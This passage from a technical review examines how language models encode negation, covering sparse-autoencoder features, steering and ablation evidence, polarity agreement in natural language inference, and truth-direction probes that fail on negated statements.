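Counting the features that are active in several languages can also exaggerate how much those languages share. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), which has three authors in common with the negation study, looked for features that help with translation in general. It found 22 candidates in Gemma 2 and 22 in Gemma 3 that recurred in all four search settings, but only one in each model improved translation across most of 23 language combinations. A feature that is active in several languages doesn't necessarily have the same effect in all of them, so the steering tests are better evidence of shared negation than the activity counts.

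### Pseudowords and a wider range of cues

Tariq and colleagues tested some of the cues missing from the translation study. Their work on Gemma-2-27B, presented at ICLR 2026, used sentences built from made-up words so that the model could not rely on what it knew about birds or gases. According to the abstract, a sparse set of features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and the researchers could use these features to reverse the model's logical conclusion. They describe the features as general operators on meaning rather than detectors of particular words.

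"Fail" is the most interesting of the four cues because it contains no negative word or prefix. But the abstract describes a set of features, which could respond to all four cues even if each feature responds to only one. The abstract doesn't give the number of features or each one's response to each cue, so it doesn't establish that any single feature responds to all four.

The study also used ablation, disabling features in early layers, which reduced later representations by about 40%. Unlike steering, this provides evidence that the later representations partly depend on the earlier features. But wrong answers wouldn't necessarily increase by 40%. With about 60% of the representation left, the model might still answer correctly, or it might fail completely if the answer depends on a threshold. The abstract doesn't report how the ablation affected answers or unrelated abilities.

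### Why a feature's label is weak evidence

Searching a public catalogue for features with "negation" in their labels can be an unreliable way to find negation cells. For example, Neuronpedia has a page for feature 12676 in a layer-10 dictionary for Gemma-2-27B, the same layer and model that Tariq and colleagues studied, though nothing identifies it as one of their features. One language model labelled it "negation and punctuation", while another described it as responding to common function words such as "a", "it", "is" and "may". Neither label has a score for how well it predicts the feature's activity.

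The feature is active on only 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,000. That is far too rare for a feature that responds to function words in general, and too rare for one that responds to every "not", which makes up roughly 0.4% of English words. The word it promotes most is "not", so the labels could both be partly right if the feature is active on some words that often come just before a negation, such as "is" and "may", and helps predict "not" as the next word. It would then help the model write negations rather than understand them. Testing this would require looking at the feature's activations in context.

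Neuronpedia also has conflicting labels for a layer-22 feature of the same model. One label is "negation", while the other limits the feature to logical symbols and words in code, such as "!" and "not". A third feature on Neuronpedia, in a dictionary for layer 13 of Llama 3.1-8B, has the label "negation phrases and words indicating absence or lack". This feature is different from the one that Nguyen and colleagues found by steering in that layer, so if its label is correct, the layer has at least two features for negation.

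### Is one of these features a grandmother cell?

These features are stronger evidence for grandmother cells than any attention head or neuron in the earlier sections. Each is a single unit in its dictionary, and the Gemma and Qwen features each control polarity in eight languages. The markers "not", "không", "pas" and "不" look nothing alike, so a unit that responds to all of them does not depend on spelling. The Halle Berry unit similarly responded to both her photograph and the letters of her name. The Qwen feature is the best candidate because it has the highest success rates overall and was inactive on the listed tokens in affirmative sentences.

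Some general evidence also suggests that SAE features are more selective than a model's own coordinates. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B. About 38% of the residual-stream coordinates were common to all four lists, compared with about 18% of the features in an SAE with about 16,000 features, and fewer in a larger SAE. They didn't test negation, and 18% is a lot of sharing for units that are each meant to have one meaning.

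One objection is that a feature is not a neuron, since thousands of neurons may each contribute a little to it. A feature therefore doesn't count as a grandmother cell in the original sense, a single physical cell, unless someone shows that one neuron produces most of it. The objection matters less if the question is whether the model has one separable variable for polarity, because the axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary.

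The objection about steering strength is harder to answer. Suppose activations have a value of 0 along the negation direction in affirmative sentences and 1 in negated ones. Subtracting four times the usual difference moves a negated sentence from 1 to −3, a value that neither kind of sentence normally has. An ablation would move it to 0. The researchers also applied the change to every source token, whereas a real "not" affects some tokens much more than others.

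Steering strength mattered a great deal in Gemma. At the layer of the chosen feature, adding the dense direction at twice the usual difference introduced negation in only 9.2% of English sentences, compared with 96.9% at four times and 67.3% at six times. In Qwen, twice the difference introduced negation in 95% of cases. The researchers used these results to set the strength for the features, which they steered at four times the length of the usual difference in all three models.

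The Vietnamese results for Llama show why a strong steering effect can't establish that the model relies on a feature. The feature was almost never active on negated Vietnamese sentences, so something else must carry the negation in most of them. Yet subtracting its vector removed the negation from 57.1% of the test sentences, and adding it introduced negation in 72.0%. The vector probably overlaps with other directions that the model uses. To test reliance, an experimenter would have to set the feature's activation to zero on negated sentences, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the "not" disappears from the translation.

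Even that test needs controls for side effects. Fereidouni and colleagues compared ways of removing a concept from a model. SAE features gave a more precise result than ordinary coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons when they set the relevant units to zero, but in 38 of 40 when they reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the concept.

Another problem is that the features found depend on the dictionary's size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Larger dictionaries contained some features for information the smaller ones had missed, and some that were narrower versions of features the smaller ones already had. Sometimes a feature in the larger dictionary combined several from the smaller one. They also trained a second autoencoder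 on the first one's vectors and used it to break down an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They attribute the combinations to the pressure for sparsity. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, a dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, but a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Training favours the nine-feature dictionary because fewer of its features are active, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

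The same could happen to negation. For 1,000 predicates, a dictionary could have 1,001 features, one for each predicate and one for "negated", with two active on every negated predicate. A dictionary with 2,000 features could instead have one for each predicate and one for its negation, such as "like" and "not like", so that only one is active at a time. Only the first dictionary would appear to contain a negation cell, although both describe the same activations.

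The Gemma feature comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 entries. The model card for this collection, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists sizes up to about a million and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. Repeating the search at those sizes would show whether the feature still appears, splits by language or merges with particular predicates.

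## Inference and truth: when negation must be combined with something else

To translate a negated sentence, a model only has to keep the negation attached to the right phrase. In natural language inference, it has to decide whether a claim follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "John did not visit Paris", then "John visited Paris" is false, "John did not visit Paris" is true, and "John visited Rome" could be true or false. The same negated premise leads to three different answers, so a unit that only detects "not" in the premise can't determine the answer.

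### Agreement is not a sum of two negations

When the premise and the claim describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities agree:

| | Claim affirmed | Claim negated |
|---|---|---|
| Premise affirmed | true | false |
| Premise negated | false | true |

Suppose a model has two perfect negation signals, a for the premise and c for the claim, each equal to 1 if the sentence is negated and 0 if not. Could a later layer detect agreement by checking whether a weighted sum of the two exceeds some threshold θ? The four cells of the table would require

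$$0 > \theta, \qquad w_a + w_c > \theta, \qquad w_a \le \theta, \qquad w_c \le \theta.$$

Adding the last two conditions gives w_a + w_c ≤ 2θ. Since θ is negative, 2θ is less than θ, so w_a + w_c is also less than θ, which contradicts the second condition. Therefore no choice of weights works. The same argument applies with the signs reversed if sums below the threshold count as agreement.

The model therefore needs another nonlinear step. Two ReLU neurons would be enough:

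$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \text{ReLU}(a - c) - \text{ReLU}(c - a).$$

One neuron is active when only the premise is negated, and the other is active when only the claim is negated. A unit that represented the result would be active when neither sentence contains "not" and inactive when exactly one does, so it would behave very differently from a negation cell.

### The Polarity Composition Hypothesis

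Doan and colleagues propose that models solve such problems by checking whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether their polarities agree. Let p be +1 for an affirmed sentence and −1 for a negated one, and let m be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. The hypothesis is that the answer depends on

$$r = m \times p_{\text{premise}} \times p_{\text{claim}},$$

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. They call this the Polarity Composition Hypothesis.

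The researchers tested the models with simple sentences such as "Jack did not visit PlaceA", and asked them to choose T, F or U. Of seven open models, only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on all three behavioural tests. Llama 3.1 8B answered T almost every time. The researchers studied the internal workings of Qwen and Phi.

When the events matched, Qwen answered every prompt correctly and Phi answered 93.3% correctly. When the subject, verb or object differed, both correctly chose U in 98.9% of cases. The last test gave the models three premises, only one of which matched the claim. Adding or removing "not" in the matching premise changed the preference between T and F 37 times as much for Qwen, and 15 times as much for Phi, as doing so in an irrelevant premise.

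The researchers looked for the variables inside the models using Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a subspace whose contents can be swapped between prompts. They gave each variable a 64-dimensional subspace and searched every second layer, at the last token of the claim and at the last token of the prompt, where the model answers.

Even if a swap succeeds, a subspace that appears to hold the claim's polarity might instead hold agreement, meaning whether the prompt's two polarities match. To tell these apart, the researchers copied the subspace from a prompt in which both polarities were reversed. This should reverse the answer if the subspace holds the claim's polarity, but leave it unchanged if it holds agreement. The table shows the lowest rate at which swaps produced the predicted answer across such controls, with the layer in brackets.

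| Variable | Phi, end of claim | Phi, answer | Qwen, end of claim | Qwen, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise polarity | 68.3% (10) | 41.7% (16) | 70.2% (16) | 15.3% (22) |
| Claim polarity | 77.0% (10) | 52.4% (16) | 88.1% (14) | 13.3% (22) |
| Polarity agreement | 99.8% (12) | 99.4% (16) | 99.9% (18) | 99.3% (24) |
| Matching events | 88.4% (12) | 68.9% (16) | 90.7% (16) | 62.9% (22) |

The polarity of each sentence is easiest to isolate at the end of the claim, while agreement remains easy to isolate up to the answer, as expected if the model combines the two polarities and then mainly uses the result. The model also depends on the agreement subspace. Replacing its values with those from randomly chosen prompts lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size.

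The researchers then took prompts in which no premise matched the claim, so the correct answer was U, and copied in both a "matching" value and an agreement value from other prompts. In Qwen, this produced the intended answer in 92.3% of cases when the target was F and 98.5% when it was T. Changing either subspace alone never succeeded in more than 2.8% of cases. Phi reached 62.8% for F and 92.3% for T. The two variables evidently interact, although this doesn't show that the model literally multiplies them.

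The agreement subspace was learned only from sentences with "did not", but swaps from those sentences to ones with "never", "failed to" and three other forms succeeded at least 98.3% of the time. On 620 examples from MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, swaps at the answer token moved the preference between T and F in the predicted direction in 84% to 95% of cases.

It is less certain that this subspace represents agreement itself. When the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the claim is true, so no swap between such prompts can distinguish agreement from truth. The list of permitted answers comes after the claim, so the subspace at the end of the claim can't simply hold the letter T, but it could still represent whether the claim is true.

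Prompts without a matching event can separate polarity agreement from the answer, because their sentences agree or disagree in polarity while the answer is always U. When Doan and colleagues copied the subspace from these prompts into prompts with a match, the answer should have stayed the same whenever the two prompts had the same agreement value. It did in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The models may compute agreement only for matching events, or they may represent it differently when there is no match. Either way, the subspace is not a general-purpose agreement unit.

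### Sixty-four directions are not 64 neurons

The researchers chose the number 64, so it doesn't measure how much space the model uses. They also tried subspaces of 16 to 512 directions, and the best result for agreement varied by no more than 2.2 percentage points. Sixteen directions are therefore nearly enough, and fewer might be, since even a single direction could hold a variable with two values.

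One direction can spread over every coordinate of the residual stream, so none of these numbers is a count of neurons. Testing whether individual coordinates carry the variable requires comparing the learned subspace with one made of whole coordinates.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this earlier for negation. Their paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced Distributed Alignment Search and applied it to BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once. They used MoNLI, a data set from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). "A man is in a taxi" implies "A man is in a car", because "taxi" is the more specific word. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "They are not playing sitars" does not imply "They are not playing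 instruments". The model has to combine negation with the relation between the two words, following the same logic as the two-by-two table.

In layer 9, the researchers found separate subspaces for negation and for the word relation. Every swap had the predicted effect when each subspace had 256 directions, and 96% did when each had 64. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with the individual coordinates that matched them most closely, accuracy dropped to 51%, about what guessing would give.

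This is unusually direct evidence that negation is not aligned with a network's own coordinates, but it has limits. The replacement procedure started from the learned directions, so it could have missed a better set of coordinates. The study also measured accuracy on the data used to train the subspaces, and two subspaces of 256 directions each take up two-thirds of BERT's 768 dimensions. It tested coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are mostly arbitrary, and not the neurons inside the MLPs.

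The researchers could split the subspace for the word relation almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The model might therefore compare the words later, although swapping the whole subspace looked exactly like changing a relation the model had already computed.

### Why a truth detector can fail on "not"

Truth also depends on whether two values agree. A sentence is true if it affirms something true or negates something false. "Paris is not in Italy" is true because "Paris is in Italy" is false.

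Researchers had trained classifiers to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that one such classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation at the end of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

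where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not the statement is negated. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmed statements and from true to false for negated ones. The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true without its negation, so t_P tracks the truth of the underlying proposition.

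A simple detector trained on affirmed statements subtracts the average false activation from the average true one. The result points along t_G + t_P. For a true negated statement, the part of the activation that depends on truth is t_G − t_P, and the detector gives it a score of

$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If the two directions are equally strong, the detector can't separate true from false negated statements. If t_P is stronger, it gets them backwards. In this example the directions are perpendicular and t_G has length 1:

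| Statement | Coordinates when t_P has length 1 | Score | Coordinates when t_P has length 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem because the detector can then use t_G alone. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in five other models, and they say that truth occupies at least two dimensions. They did not test whether changing the activations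 along these directions would change a model's output.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reproduced the reversal in a small model. A detector trained only on affirmative statements scored 0.981 on affirmed facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, a negative cosine means that t_P is stronger than t_G, by a factor of about 1.6 if the two are perpendicular.

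The balance between t_P and t_G changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained detectors at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Detectors trained on affirmed statements about cities labelled almost all negated ones backwards in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them from the middle layers onward. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, and t_G dominated later. Explained variation grows with the square of a direction's length, so t_P was about twice as strong as t_G at layer 7. This puts layer 7 close to the right-hand side of the table and layer 12 close to the left.

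Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, and they interpret the early direction as mainly capturing polarity. The formula suggests, more specifically, that early layers represent whether Paris is in France and later layers represent whether the whole sentence is true. Detectors also depended on the prompt. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it.

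In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) identified three perpendicular directions in Llama 2 without using truth labels, one each for the truth of the sentence, the truth of the proposition without its negation, and polarity. If each variable is +1 or −1, any one of them is the product of the other two. A model that starts with polarity and the truth of the proposition therefore needs a nonlinear step to compute the truth of the sentence.

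### Useful units that fail a selectivity test

A unit can be essential to these tasks and still look useless as a negation detector. For example, a neuron might be active exactly when the premise and the claim have the same polarity. In a test with equal numbers of all four polarity combinations, it would be active for half of the negated premises and half of the affirmed ones, so its maximum informedness for negation would be 0. Yet if the model relied on that neuron alone to detect agreement, removing it would reduce accuracy on matching events to chance. A neuron aligned with t_P would also fail as a negation detector on a balanced set of true and false statements.

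Other combinations of test sentences can make a mixed unit look perfectly selective. The neuron that computes ReLU(a − c) is active only when the premise is negated and the claim is affirmed. If an experimenter used only affirmed claims, it would respond to every negated premise and no affirmed premises. This would satisfy even the strict localist criterion. If the claims were negated, it would never respond.
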